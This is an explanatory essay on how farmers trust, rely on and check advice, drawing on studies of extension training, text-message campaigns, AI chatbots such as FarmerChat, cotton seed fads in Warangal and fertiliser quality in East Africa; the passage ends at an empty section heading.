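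In Ecuador, growers of naranjilla, a fruit used for juice, doubted the motives of visiting technicians, who they said might be trying to sell something, win votes or stop them cutting down trees. Buck and Alwang (2011), in *Agricultural extension, trust, and learning*, studied whether these suspicions affect what farmers learn, and Buck (2011) gives a full account in *Essays on Water Resource Economics and Agricultural Extension*.

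The researchers measured trust with a game played for money. A farmer decided how much of a small sum to send to an anonymous partner. The researchers tripled that amount, and the partner chose how much to give back. Each of the 140 farmers played once with another farmer from the community and once with a technician. About three in ten sent more to the technician than to the other farmer.

The farmers also attended a training session on naranjilla pests and answered 24 yes-or-no questions about farm chemicals. The half tested after the training averaged 49.7%, and the half tested before it averaged 46.5%. That difference could easily be chance, and guessing would produce about the same scores. But some farmers trusted the technician more than their fellow farmers, and the training raised their scores by about 15 percentage points more than it raised everyone else's.

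Buck and Alwang counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the training. A farmer who understood the technician but disagreed because of years of experience with the chemical would have lost marks. The test therefore measured acceptance as well as learning, and it did not cover what farmers later did in their fields or whether they checked the technician's advice. The session did not noticeably change how much farmers trusted technicians, whereas in Gujarat trust rose a great deal over two years of weekly calls.

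Similar experiments elsewhere also link trust to learning, though sometimes weakly. *Does trust in the extension source improve learning outcomes?* reports that trust in government agents and farmer-trainers added about 3 percentage points to test scores in Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Who did the training mattered more, and the best trainer varied by country. Farmer-trainers raised scores by 19 points in Zambia but lowered them by 10 in Zimbabwe, where government agents raised them by 12. Mesfin, Tessema and colleagues found that farmers in Ethiopia learned more from extension agents than from model farmers, and that how much they learned depended partly on trust.

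The Ethiopian result may differ from that of BenYishay and Mobarak's trial, where peer farmers succeeded, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Scores on a test after a training session depend on clear teaching, which professionals may do better, while adoption two years later may depend more on seeing a technique work on a farm like one's own. The test scores in these training experiments don't measure whether farmers check the advice they get.

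### What text messages changed

Farmers can also act on advice without much of a relationship with the sender. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) pooled six trials of text messages to maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda, with 128,000 participants in total. The messages recommended lime, which reduces soil acidity, and, in four of the trials, kinds of fertiliser that few farmers were using.

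The texts raised the odds that a farmer followed the advice by 22%, or about 2 percentage points. Adding a phone call from a field officer or telling farmers that the advice drew on local soil data made no detectable difference. Repeating the messages helped a little. The effect on purchases faded after one season unless the texts were sent again, and it was about the same whether or not farmers already knew about the products. Fabregas and colleagues suggest that the texts worked partly by reminding farmers of the decision. A farmer who acts on a reminder may not trust the sender any more than before.

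The researchers counted purchases using the sales records of an organisation that supplied farmers directly and discount coupons that farmers redeemed in local shops. The effect on lime use looked larger in the surveys than in these records. Some of the gap may be real, since farmers could have bought lime elsewhere. But in one project, farmers whose answers did not match the records were less able to name the shop, and more likely to name a seller who had not stocked lime at the time. For fertiliser, surveys and records gave similar results. Self-reports of following advice can therefore be too high even on a subject as harmless as lime, which is a reason for caution about the Gujarat results and about surveys of chatbot users.

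Purchases are a measure of reliance, but farmers may also buy an input to test the advice. The text programmes aimed to get farmers to experiment, and a farmer who buys one bag of lime for a corner of her field is doing so. She looks the same in the sales records as a farmer who spreads a bag without leaving untreated ground for comparison. Fabregas and colleagues had no data on yields, so they relied on agronomists' figures for the inputs' effect on maize to estimate that such programmes bring benefits worth 46 times their cost.

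### Trust in AI advisers

Farmers who use AI advisers report very high trust in surveys. The research company 60 Decibels (2025), working with Digital Green, interviewed 450 Kenyan users of Digital Green's chatbot, FarmerChat, in July and August 2025. *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, its summary of the results, reports that 99% of users called the recommendations trustworthy and seven in ten said they had applied one in the previous 30 days.

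The interviewers also checked these claims against the chatbot's logs. They reminded each farmer of their last three questions, without showing the answers, and asked what the farmer had done. Two-thirds said they had acted on the chatbot's reply, and 80% of those, or about half of the users, described an action that at least partly matched it. This is better evidence of reliance than a simple yes, but the actions are still self-reported, and some farmers might have taken them anyway.

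60 Decibels does not report how many users checked the advice, but 87% said they could not easily find a good alternative to FarmerChat, which suggests that a second opinion would often have been hard to get.

Other Kenyan farmers were much less impressed. In *Understanding Farmer Information Ecosystems in Kenya*, a working paper from the agricultural research network CGIAR, Ng'ang'a, Grossi and colleagues (2025) showed AI-written advice to 120 farmers in focus groups in four counties. The farmers found it fairly clear, scoring it 1.58 out of 2, but had little trust in it. They doubted the source, particularly when the advice came by text message, and many preferred extension officers or local radio. They also complained that it lacked local examples. The groups judged how clear, relevant and trustworthy the advice was, but the study did not examine whether farmers checked it.

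These two results are compatible because the farmers came to the advice in different ways. 60 Decibels interviewed people who had chosen to use the chatbot and kept using it. Suppose 100 farmers try a chatbot and 60 of them distrust it. If 59 of those 60 give it up, 98% of the remaining 41 users will trust it, even though most of the farmers who tried it did not. The focus groups included farmers who had no such experience with the chatbot and were judging sample messages rather than answers to their own questions. An unfamiliar phone message is also easy to mistake for a scam or an advertisement, so scepticism about it may be reasonable.

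Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Gujarat, a lottery decided which farmers got the phone line, surveyors followed up with them whether or not they had used it, and trust still rose. So regular use probably builds trust, at least in a service that is mostly good. Applying this to chatbots is an inference, because human agronomists answered the questions in Gujarat, and a charity with a history in the area supported them.

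That charity may have mattered a good deal. *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension* (High, Singh and Nemes, 2025), a case study of Farmer.Chat in four countries, concludes that the tool will reach its potential only as part of social networks that farmers already trust. This fits what the Kenyan focus groups said about extension officers. In the experiments, however, adding personal contact to a phone service made little difference. The yearly meeting in Gujarat was included in case farmers would not trust a purely digital service. Farmers invited to it used the phone line for about an hour longer over the two years than those who had only the phone, but the two groups' other results rarely differed. In East Africa, calls from field officers added nothing to the effect of the text messages.

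However, one meeting a year is a weak test of a familiar person's influence, and everyone in the Gujarat trial lived in an area where the charity had already worked. Cole and Fernando list the role of existing trust in the charity as an open question. If a trusted officer makes farmers readier to believe a chatbot, that could help them when the advice is good, but it could also lead them to skip checking it, unless the officer reviews the answers as well as recommending the app.

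A randomised trial of Farmer.Chat, running in Kenya until March 2027, could show how access affects farmers who did not seek out the tool. Abate (2025) registered the trial as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* and plans to include 3,000 households in 600 villages in Nakuru County. A quarter of the villages get help installing the app and advice on how to phrase questions, a quarter get a short motivational video featuring a local farmer, a quarter get both, and the rest get neither. Because the app is always introduced by someone who helps set it up, the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of that introduction.

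The registered outcomes include farmers' use of extension services, knowledge, farming practices, ability to make decisions, productivity and income, but not their trust in advice or whether they check it. Separate user tests of FarmerChat in India and Kenya, planned to run until 2027, ask farmers about trust, according to Rural 21. Researchers in those tests also watch farmers and extension agents use the app in the field, where they could see whether a farmer calls someone else before spraying.

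## Why did cotton farmers in Warangal stop testing seeds?

Warangal is a cotton district in southern India, formerly in the state of Andhra Pradesh and now in Telangana. Its farmers buy new hybrid seed every year, and shopkeepers, company salesmen and neighbours all have views on which brand to choose. In *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal*, the anthropologist Stone (2007) recorded how much land farmers gave to brands they had never grown before. Most studies of farm advice measure whether farmers trust or follow it, but this measure is closer to whether they check it. A farmer can compare a new brand with her usual one at harvest only if she keeps part of her land for the usual one.

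The question mattered because of Bt cotton, which is genetically modified to produce its own insecticide. Its share of sales in Warangal's seed shops rose from 1% in 2003 to 62% in 2005. Monsanto, which developed the gene, said farmers had planted small areas first and expanded once they saw consistent benefits. By that account, farmers rushed to Bt cotton because they had tested it carefully.

Stone did about 45 weeks of fieldwork in Warangal and in Hyderabad, the state capital, between 2000 and 2006. He and the economist A. Sudarshan Reddy ran censuses of farm households in 2003, 2004 and 2005, starting with four villages and ending with nine. The last census covered 521 households that grew cotton. Stone also interviewed 24 farmers at length and surveyed 37 seed dealers in Warangal city, who had sold 125 brands of cotton seed from 61 companies in three years.

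### How much land went to untried seed

In 2003, before Bt seed had spread, 59.3% of Warangal farmers' seed choices were brands they were planting for the first time. Of the households that planted anything new, 70% planted new seed on all their cotton land, so the median share was 100%. In the 1940s, by contrast, the sociologists Ryan and Gross found that maize farmers in Iowa had first tried hybrid seed on a median of 30% of their maize land.

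| Village | Households planting a new brand | Gave new seed all their cotton land | Gave it half or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravuru | 18 | 100% | 0% |
| Kalleda | 13 | 85% | 15% |
| Pathipally | 23 | 78% | 13% |
| Tekumatla | 31 | 74% | 6% |
| Saireddipally | 14 | 57% | 29% |
| Gudeppad | 52 | 54% | 21% |
| All six | 151 | 70% | 15% |

Small farms explain part of the gap with Iowa. The median household had two acres of cotton, and 30% of that is only 0.6 acres. Shops also sold seed in one-acre packs, though a farmer could split a pack. The figures may slightly overstate the lack of testing, because they seem to add together all the new brands a household planted. A farmer who planted only two new brands, side by side, would count as giving all her land to new seed, even though she could compare the two.

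But farmers knew little about what they had planted. In the 2004 census, 45% did not know how much water their main brand would need, and 38% did not know whether it would resist any pests. Most said they knew how big its bolls (the pods that hold the fibre) would be, but many were probably wrong. In 2005, 280 growers of RCH-2-Bt, that year's most popular brand, told Stone's team what size of boll they expected. The bolls were medium according to the producer's figures, but only 44% of the growers said so, and the rest split almost evenly between large and small.

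It is less certain that these farmers once tested more. Hybrid cotton spread through Warangal in the early 1990s, and Stone had no earlier survey, only the memories of elderly farmers who had replanted a handful of local varieties. Rice is a better comparison, because many of the same households grow it. Stone says farmers rely more on what they have seen a seed do when they choose rice than when they choose cotton. Most rice seed is not hybrid, and companies rarely advertise it. *Cultivating Knowledge* (Flachs 2016), a thesis on later fieldwork in the region, also compares the two crops. It describes knowledge persisting in rice fields while environmental learning broke down in cotton. So the farmers could still learn from their fields, and the difficulty lay in cotton seed and how companies sold it.

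### Gemini and Chitra

In most of the villages, one brand after another became the favourite and then almost disappeared. JK Durga's yields in 2003 were unremarkable, but it rose to almost 40% of cotton choices in Tekumatla in 2004, then fell to 4% a year later. Ganesh had the best average yield in Gudeppad in 2003, but farmers there largely dropped it the next year. Neighbouring villages with the same soils and access to the same shops often had different favourites.

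Stone traced two of these fads in detail. A new company, whose main owner came from near the village of Kalleda, launched Gemini cotton seed in 2003. Many Kalleda farmers bought their seed from a dealer in Warangal city whose family had long acted as patrons to small farmers. The dealer was Gemini's main distributor and earned a high margin on it. He recommended it strongly, as did a local politician related to the owner by marriage. The company also gave scratch cards to farmers who paid in advance. One large farmer had grown Gemini in 2003 and apparently got a good yield, though no better than others got from other brands. Gemini became the village favourite in 2004.

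Stone interviewed 12 farmers who grew Gemini cotton. None had chosen it for a specific trait, beyond expecting a "good yield", and only two had seen it growing the year before. The most common reason they gave was that other farmers were planting it. By 2005 it had almost disappeared from Kalleda. When Stone asked a group of farmers why, one said the bolls were too small, and several said they just wanted to try something new.

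Chitra seed's success in Gudeppad depended on one admired farmer, whom Stone calls Nagaraju Reddy. In 2003, a salesman who had grown up in the village gave him a free box of it. The crop did well, and the salesman brought farmers from the area to see it. The next year Chitra was the most popular brand in the village. Of 25 growers who gave a main reason for choosing it, 16 named Nagaraju. The farmers Stone interviewed could say nothing specific about what they had seen in his field. Chitra, too, had almost disappeared by 2005.

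Nagaraju had run something like a trial that year by planting five brands. Chitra yielded about 15 quintals an acre (a quintal is 100 kg), three others about 14, and the fifth about 10. Visitors could not have seen a one-quintal difference by looking, and one season on one farm is weak evidence. They mostly learned that a good farmer was growing Chitra, but he was also growing the four brands the salesman wasn't promoting.

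Stone's censuses measured reliance by what farmers planted, and one kind of checking by how much land they gave each seed. They did not count farmers who compared their crop with a neighbour's. Stone says farmers placed great trust in dealers' recommendations, but he did not measure that trust on a scale.

### Why a trial taught so little

Stone calls what happened in Warangal *agricultural deskilling*. He defines skill as the ability to get good results from a technology as conditions change, which farmers learn from their own trials and from one another. Cotton farmers still have to choose seeds, whereas factory workers may no longer need a skill once a machine has taken it over. Stone compares the farmer to a chef who must keep inventing dishes while someone swaps the labels on the ingredients and the stove's temperature keeps changing. He gives three causes of deskilling, each making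 environmental learning harder or less accurate.

Inconsistent effects make seed tests less accurate. Insects might attack one field but not the next, and pests can become resistant to sprays. Irrigation also varied from farm to farm. In 2003, the average yield across brands was 7.9 quintals an acre, with a standard deviation of 3.3. If one brand truly yields a quintal more than another, and yields of each vary between farms with a standard deviation of 3, a farmer who compares her field of one brand with a neighbour's field of the other will see the better brand do worse about four times in ten. Two plots on her own farm would make a fairer test, but she might still need several seasons to be sure, and she could easily blame the seed for insect damage.

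She also couldn't be sure which seed she was testing. Packs of the same brand might hold different seed, because of careless production or fraud, so a farmer could run a perfect trial of one pack and learn little about the next. Different brands might hold the same seed, and a local expert told Stone that the popular brand Bunny was identical to four others. Companies sometimes renamed a brand that had lost its popularity and sold it as new. One government inspector covered Warangal city and visited fewer than half the dealers. The inspector tested samples for purity and germination, but didn't check whether the seed was the kind named on the box.

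The third cause was the rapid turnover of seed brands. Of the 78 brands that the surveyed dealers sold in 2005, only 24 had been around since 2003. A trial takes a season, and its result is useful only while the brand is still on sale. Farmers' liking for new brands made this worse by encouraging companies to launch more.

All three causes make checking less worthwhile under the rule p × d × L > c. Inconsistent effects and unreliable labels lower d, the chance that a trial exposes a poor brand. When brands turn over rapidly, a trial loses most of its value for later decisions but still takes the same amount of land and attention.

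Copying others is reasonable when a farmer's own trials are expensive or inaccurate, but it works only if somebody has tested the seed. David Cleveland, an environmental scientist who commented on Stone's article, suggested that farmers might be copying richer neighbours who experimented more. Stone replied that the larger farmers did plant more new brands, but they planted them on most or all of their cotton land. Their neighbours were copying brands that the larger farmers were trying or had tried the year before, not brands that those farmers had found to be best.

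### Eleven years of fads

Farmers kept copying one another's seed choices after Bt cotton had taken over. In *Rhythms of the herd*, Stone, Flachs and Diepenbrock (2014) analysed 11 years of seed choices in the same villages and found that farmers had come to follow one another even more closely and that the fads had become cyclical. The researchers argue that farmers' own behaviour, rather than any outside event, produced the cycle and its timing.

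In *Cultivating Knowledge*, a book that grew out of his thesis, Flachs (2019) writes that a seed brand typically gains popularity for a year, stays at the top for a year and declines for a year. In 2011, more than 60% of cotton farmers in the sample bought one or both of two brands that a single company marketed as a pair. By 2013 they were abandoning both. Companies had released hundreds of Bt cotton brands by then, and the total later passed 1,200.

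Flachs surveyed farmers between 2012 and 2014 and found more testing than Stone's figures might suggest. Many farmers, especially those with more land, planted several brands and compared them, but they largely disregarded the results the next season. Most kept a brand for only one season, and farmers who had grown a brand were less likely to choose it in future. One farmer had planted the same brand for nine years, then dropped it for one he had never tried because "everyone was planting this seed this year".

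Flachs and two colleagues mapped seed choices in two villages and found that the best predictor of a farmer's choice was whether the farmer with the nearest field had planted the same brand. Yield did not predict choice. This fits with farmers copying their neighbours, though neighbours may also use the same shop and hear the same sales talk. Flachs also compared the six most popular brands of 2013 and found no clear difference in yield. The highest average was about a quarter above the lowest, but yields of a single brand varied more than that from farm to farm.

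Flachs also points out that the person who chose the seed was often not the one who knew the plants best, since men usually bought it and hired women did most of the weeding and picking. He went with one farmer, whom he calls Shiva, to a shop in Warangal, where Shiva asked the clerk for whatever was good that year. The clerk said all his seeds were good, then told him to buy a brand called ATM because many people were buying it. The exchange took moments. Shiva belonged to a tribal minority, and after he left, the clerk complained to Flachs that such customers did not know what they were buying.

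Flachs thinks Indian policymakers could help most by slowing or regulating the arrival of new brands, according to *Faced with choice overload*, Purdue University's summary of his research. That would address how quickly brands change, but it would not stop a company from putting the wrong seed in the box.

### Was it a mistake to copy?

Stephen Brush, an anthropologist who also commented on Stone's article, was not fully convinced that the farmers had been deskilled. American maize farmers also stopped saving and selecting their own seed, but they gained access to professional breeders' work and learned to handle loans and futures markets. Brush thought the confusion in Warangal might be temporary. He also noted that yields vary so much that farmers would struggle to learn from them even without competing sales claims.

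Stone replied that American farmers could still choose sensibly because their seeds were fairly consistent and recognisable and changed at a moderate pace. The later data show stronger fads after 11 years, which also counts against the idea that the confusion would soon pass. Brush's point about yields still holds, and Stone's own figures support it.

Another commentator, Pierre-Benoit Joly, suggested that farmers followed fashion because the brands hardly differed. If so, choosing the wrong brand would do little harm, and a trial would not be worth the trouble. Stone answered that the differences could be large. In 2004 a bacterial disease ravaged some brands but not others, and fake seed could ruin a whole crop. Flachs's yield figures support Joly's view in ordinary years and for widely grown brands. They are weaker evidence about rare disasters, which a small trial in a good year would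 probably miss as well.

Copying also helped spread a technology that worked fairly well. *Field versus Farm in Warangal* (Stone, 2010) compared four villages in 2003, when almost nobody planted Bt cotton, and in 2007, when everybody did. In 2007, yields were 18% higher and farmers sprayed insecticide 55% less often. The villages with the least access to information gained most. Because the comparison covers only two years, weather and other changes could explain some of the difference, and insects that Bt does not kill were becoming a serious problem. But farmers who had done little testing still got better results in the field than before.

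Saireddipally was the exception, with no significant change in yield. Most of its people came from families that had moved from the coast, where farmers had long grown crops for sale, and they were richer and better educated than farmers in the other villages. Their favourite brands had changed more gradually, although they too joined the rush to RCH-2-Bt in 2005. Stone thinks they relied more on environmental learning, and points to their greater use of small trial plots. That evidence is thin, because only four of 14 households there limited new seed to half their cotton land or less, compared with 11 of 52 in Gudeppad, where fads were strong.

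The contrast with Gujarat, in western India, is sharper because farmers there did test seeds. An illegal Bt hybrid appeared there around 1999 and did very well. After the government banned it, farmers got its parent lines and began breeding their own versions. Esha Shah, who studied them, reports that they tried several local female lines over three or four seasons before settling on one. Farmers in Gujarat could also buy loose seed, which made small trials easier. They knew better than farmers in Warangal what they were planting, and their seed changed more slowly, so Stone's three causes were weaker there.

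The two regions differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that those causes explain the gap. The Gujarat growers were free to experiment partly because they had wealth and cheap labour. Shah describes them as historically powerful farmers who left much of the fieldwork to tenants, and says that producing the hybrid seed depended on badly paid children, mostly girls.

### Dealers who had tried the seed themselves

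Dealers have great influence because many farmers ask them for advice. In a national survey in 2018–19, 20% of Indian farm households said they relied on input dealers for technical advice, 23% on other farmers and 3% on extension agents. Dar, de Janvry and colleagues (2022) report these figures in *Private Input Suppliers as Information Agents for Technology Adoption in Agriculture*, where they also test whether dealers could spread a useful seed.

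The trial covered 72 administrative areas, called blocks, in the eastern state of Odisha. The seed was Swarna-Sub1, a rice that survives up to two weeks of flooding and yields as much as similar rice in a normal year. In half the blocks, the researchers helped the government extension service give seed to selected farmers, set up demonstration fields and hold a field day. In the other half, they gave the same amount of seed and a leaflet to private dealers, then left them alone. Of those dealers, 83% said they would try some themselves, and 63% said they would give some to good customers.

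A year later, 9.8% of farmers in the dealer blocks were growing Swarna-Sub1, compared with 6.3% in the other blocks. Among farmers at higher risk of flooding, adoption rose from 3.6% to about 9.5%, while those at lower risk were no more likely to adopt. The difference between higher-risk and lower-risk farmers was only weakly significant, but it suggests that the dealers had not simply pushed the seed on everyone.

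Two years after the dealers got the seed, Dar and colleagues sent people posing as customers to about 300 dealers. In the blocks that had not used dealers, 51% of the dealers mentioned Swarna-Sub1 when asked which varieties to consider. In the dealer blocks, the share was 12 to 13 percentage points higher.

These dealers had different incentives from the one who sold Gemini. The state fixed the same wholesale and retail prices for almost all the rice varieties they sold, so they gained nothing by steering a farmer from one to another. They could earn more only by selling more seed, and a satisfied customer might come back in later years. The rice seed also avoided the problems Stone found in cotton, because it was a single named variety with one clear advantage and dealers were still selling it in 2020. The trial therefore does not show that informing dealers would have worked in Warangal.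 Like most such trials, it measured reliance and did not record whether farmers tested the rice before planting it widely. Even if they did not, many could still benefit from a test the dealer had already made.

### Do the same causes apply to AI models?

None of these farmers was choosing an AI adviser, so applying Stone's three causes to chatbots is an inference. Inconsistency partly applies. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so one successful check is weaker evidence about the next answer than it would be with a more consistent adviser. But many users, including programmers, can test an answer at once, without weather or insects confusing the result. A farmer who asks a chatbot which seed to buy has to deal with both inconsistent answers and inconsistent results in the field.

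Poor recognisability applies more directly, at least to people who use AI through an ordinary app. When a company changes the model behind a familiar name, the old model's good answers may be a poor guide to the new one, much as a trial of one pack of seed may be a poor guide to the next. Two apps with different names may also run on the same model, in which case checking one against the other helps little. Programmers who connect to a model directly can often choose a dated version and keep it for a while, so their tests stay useful for longer.

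How much the speed of change matters depends on how often someone asks questions and how soon she learns whether the answers were right. The average Kenyan user of FarmerChat asks about 25 questions a year, so if the model changed every six months, she would ask each version about 12. Even if she checked every answer, she would make fewer checks per version than the user in the worked example, who stopped checking after 16 checks found no errors. An office worker who asks 20 questions a day could make 16 checks in one day.

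A new AI model is also more likely to improve on the last one than a new brand of cotton is, so accepting an update without testing it is less risky on average. But an overall improvement can hide a decline in something the user cares about, as when GPT-4o lost precision after Digital Green gave it extra training. A user can test each new version in minutes with a few questions whose answers she already knows, while a cotton farmer who wants to test a new brand has to set aside land and wait until harvest.

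## Why do harvests teach farmers so little about advice?

A harvest depends on rain, pests, soil and labour as well as advice, so farmers sometimes get a poor crop after following good advice, or a good crop after following bad advice. Cotton growers in Warangal had this problem with seed, and it is just as serious with fertiliser, because nobody can see how strong it is.

Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, measured how far the results overlap. They grew maize on 450 small plots at five research stations in Uganda. Some plots got full-strength urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser, some got urea that the researchers had diluted with sand, and some got none. Staff managed all the plots the same way and did not know which was which. On plots sown with farmers' own seed, each extra percentage point of nitrogen in the fertiliser added about 49 kg of maize per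 hectare. But yields on plots with the same fertiliser had a standard deviation of 770 kg per hectare.

### What one poor harvest shows

Suppose a dealer tells a farmer that his urea is full strength. Based on the Ugandan plots, full-strength urea (46% nitrogen) gives an average of about 4.2 tonnes of maize per hectare, and urea with 32% nitrogen gives about 3.5. The farmer thinks it equally likely that the dealer is right or that he always sells the weaker urea. She then harvests 3.5 tonnes per hectare, the average for the weaker urea.

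Under Bayes' rule, she should multiply her starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this harvest is with weak urea than with full-strength urea. If yields follow a bell curve, that ratio is

exp(½ × (0.7 ÷ 0.77)²) ≈ 1.5

The poor harvest raises the farmer's estimate of the chance that the urea is weak from 50% to 60%. Full-strength urea would give a harvest this poor or worse nearly one time in five. If the dealer does sell weak urea, she will need about seven harvests, on average, to be 95% sure of it.

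Most advisers are harder to judge than this dealer because they are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Suppose a good adviser is right 90% of the time and a bad one 60%. As before, harvests average 4.2 tonnes after right advice and 3.5 tonnes after wrong advice. The same poor harvest now raises the probability that she has the bad adviser only from 50% to 53%. She would need about 80 harvests to be 95% sure, or 40 years' worth at two harvests a year.

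Yields vary more on ordinary farms than on research stations. In a national survey of Ugandan farms over several years, maize yields had a standard deviation of about 70% of the average, compared with 29% on the unfertilised trial plots. But a farmer knows whether there was a drought and can see how her neighbours' crops did, so she can allow for some of the variation. Farmers can also learn if they persist. *The complexity of multidimensional learning in agriculture* (2024) describes Kenyan farmers who tried several new inputs and practices. Their profits did not rise at first and may have fallen, but they kept experimenting, and profits gradually improved over six seasons.

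### Fertiliser tests in Uganda and Tanzania

Bold and colleagues also sent people posing as customers to 129 Ugandan shops, where they bought 369 samples of urea. The samples contained on average 31% less nitrogen than they should have, and none was full strength. Price did not predict quality. Farmers living nearby expected, on average, 38% of the nitrogen to be missing, which was about right, though even close neighbours disagreed.

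*Misperceived quality* (Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues, 2021) found almost the opposite in the Morogoro region of Tanzania, where fertiliser met industry standards but farmers believed dealers were adulterating it. According to the University of Illinois' *Tanzania farmers distrust fertilizer quality, are less willing to pay for it*, the team bought more than 600 samples from 225 dealers, and only a small percentage fell slightly short. When the researchers told farmers that some urea had passed a laboratory test, the farmers offered about 50% more for it. *Restoring Trust* (Michelson, Magomba and Maertens, 2024), a later survey of the same region, found that 77% of farmers had doubts about the urea in their local markets. On average they expected two bags in ten to be bad, although fewer than 1% of the urea samples had been short of nitrogen.

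Some of these farmers were checking the fertiliser by its appearance, which could not work because poor storage and transport can spoil the look of urea without affecting its nitrogen. More than 30% of the samples looked bad, with dirt, clumps or bits of stick in them, and farmers would pay less for those.

It is not clear why the Ugandan and Tanzanian results differ so much. The markets may really have been different. Ugandan shops repack fertiliser into small packages, which gives dishonest sellers a chance to adulterate it, but Tanzanian dealers also sell it by the scoop from open bags. Urea is also hard to adulterate at a profit because it is already one of the cheapest fertilisers. To remove 31% of the nitrogen, a seller would have to replace nearly a third of the bag with something even cheaper.

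Laboratory error is another possible explanation. Bold and colleagues used a single laboratory in Uganda, whereas Fairbairn, Michelson and colleagues (2016) had the same Tanzanian samples tested in several laboratories in East Africa and the United States, so an error was less likely to go undetected. But the Ugandan laboratory tested each sample three times and measured the correct 46% nitrogen in urea bought directly from a wholesaler, so its readings were not all too low.

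Most other evidence agrees with the Tanzanian result. In *Non-Labor Input Quality and Small Farms in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Michelson, Gourlay and Wollburg (2022) reviewed the available tests and concluded that nitrogen shortages in urea are "exceedingly rare". Michelson also led the Tanzanian studies, but the review draws on reports by outside agencies as well. It found that shortages are more common in fertilisers with several nutrients, and that some weedkillers have serious quality problems, so a farmer who distrusts everything in the shop will sometimes be right. The Ugandan shops were probably an exception or a measurement error. Either way, the yield calculation above holds, because the researchers diluted the urea on the trial plots themselves.

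### Blaming the fertiliser

Noise alone would slow farmers in learning that their fertiliser is good, but it would not stop them. Hoel, Michelson and colleagues (2024), in *Misattribution prevents learning*, offer a reason why Tanzanian farmers might never learn it. *Misattribution* means blaming or crediting the wrong cause. When good and bad products can lead to the same outcome, people may blame poor product quality for a result that bad luck or bad management caused.

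Norton (2020), one of the team, describes an early version of the model and the interviews that led to it in his master's thesis, *Ambiguity and Credence Quality*. An officer at Tanzania's fertiliser regulator told him about tobacco growers who complained of fake fertiliser after their plants became yellow and stunted. The officer tested the fertiliser and found it was pure. Farmers tended to describe fertiliser as either perfectly good or bad, and dealers and companies had led them to expect large harvests from the good kind.

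In the thesis, the model works like this:

1. The farmer believes that every bag is either good or bad, and wants to know what share of the bags on sale are good.
2. She has heard conflicting reports, so she starts with nine rival beliefs, centred on 10% good, 20% good and so on up to 90%.
3. Each season she sees the harvests of 52 neighbours who used fertiliser. She counts any harvest below a certain level as a bad bag and any harvest above a higher level as a good bag, and ignores those in between.
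4. She adds these counts to each of her beliefs. A belief of the form Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + good bags, β + bad bags), much as the chatbot user in the earlier example added up her clean checks.
5. She sets aside any belief that explains the season's counts much less well than her best one does, though a later season can bring it back.

The mistake is in the third step. In Norton's simulation, every bag was good, so every poor harvest had some other cause. Across 1,000 runs, the farmer still believed, on average, that 24% of bags were bad after 25 seasons and 1,300 harvests.

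More harvests would not help her. Suppose 15% of harvests fall below the lower level and 75% are above the higher one. Of every 100 harvests, she counts 90, and 15 of those look like bad bags, so she will settle on the belief that one bag in six is bad. Norton's simulated farmer reached almost exactly that belief when she began with a single open-minded belief, and became more pessimistic when she began with nine.

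Norton also tried several changes that governments or charities might bring about.

| Change to the simulation | Share of bags she believes are bad after 25 seasons |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| A subsidy means 50% more neighbours use fertiliser | 24% |
| An information campaign removes her four gloomiest starting beliefs | 24% |
| Advice suited to each plot makes her slower to blame the fertiliser | 18% |
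| She stops blaming fertiliser for poor harvests | 1% |

The last change works partly because Norton assumed that all the fertiliser is good. The farmer still counts good harvests as evidence of good fertiliser but now ignores poor ones, so she ends up believing the truth. If the fertiliser were all weak, she would become just as confident that it was good.

Economists call a product an *experience good* if buyers can judge it by using it, and a *credence good* if they can't judge it reliably even after using it. Hoel and colleagues conclude that fertiliser is a credence good, although farmers treat it as an experience good. By the same reasoning, much farm advice is also a credence good.

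If the model is right, farmers should have more doubts where the weather is less predictable. Norton compared 1,341 Ugandan farmers' beliefs about local fertiliser with 30 years of local rainfall records. As predicted, farmers thought a smaller share of the fertiliser was good in places where rainfall had varied more. But the statistical model explained only about 2% of the differences in farmers' beliefs, and places with unreliable rain may differ in other ways that affect trust.

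### Sharing the test results

Farmers who cannot judge fertiliser by their harvests might still trust laboratory tests. In the *Restoring Trust* trial, Michelson and colleagues randomly chose half of about 100 markets in Morogoro to receive the results of the earlier urea tests. They gave shops posters and pamphlets saying that urea from that market was good quality, and held meetings in nearby villages to explain the results. Sokoine University of Agriculture, which is well known and trusted in the region, took part.

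The sample covered 148 villages, half of them in the treatment group, with about ten households in each. The meetings took place around the start of 2019. A separate team interviewed 1,479 farmers beforehand and reached 995 of them by phone later that year. The table compares farmers in treatment villages with those in control villages.

| Outcome | Effect of the information | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
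| Bad bags expected out of ten | 0.6 fewer | −30% |
| Farmers with any doubt about quality | About 10 percentage points fewer | −12% |
| Farmers who bought urea | 10 percentage points more | +27% |
| Fertiliser used per acre | 5.6 kg more | +46% |

Most of the new buyers had never used fertiliser before, but farmers who had already used it did not buy significantly more urea. More than half of the farmers in the treatment villages still had some doubts, and farmers within the same village disagreed more than before. The researchers found no effect on maize yields, but measured them in only 29 villages.

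These results measure trust and reliance. The farmers did not test anything and trusted what the university told them about samples that researchers had bought in 2015 and 2016. The purchases are self-reported, and farmers who had attended a meeting about urea might have been more willing to say they had bought some. The sales that dealers reported give only weak support for an increase in purchases. A standard analysis found no significant rise in urea sales, while a method designed for data with a few very large sellers estimated an increase of almost 5%.

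A third of the farmers did not take part in the phone survey, though the share was similar in both groups. Despite these weaknesses, the trial is good evidence that a credible test can change beliefs that years of harvests had not changed. Here the test brought farmers' trust closer to the urea's true quality. But if the urea got worse in later years, farmers would be just as slow to learn this from their harvests.

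The trial's result may differ from that of Norton's simulation, in which an information campaign made almost no difference, because Norton measured beliefs after 25 seasons and the trial followed farmers for less than a year. If his model is right, the farmers' doubts could return after a few poor harvests. He also worried that certifying fertiliser could raise farmers' expectations and make them quicker to blame it. Hoel and colleagues nevertheless recommend quality assurance programmes in the published article. Only a longer trial could show whether farmers who have seen a test result keep believing it after a bad season.

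### Evidence that farmers overlooked

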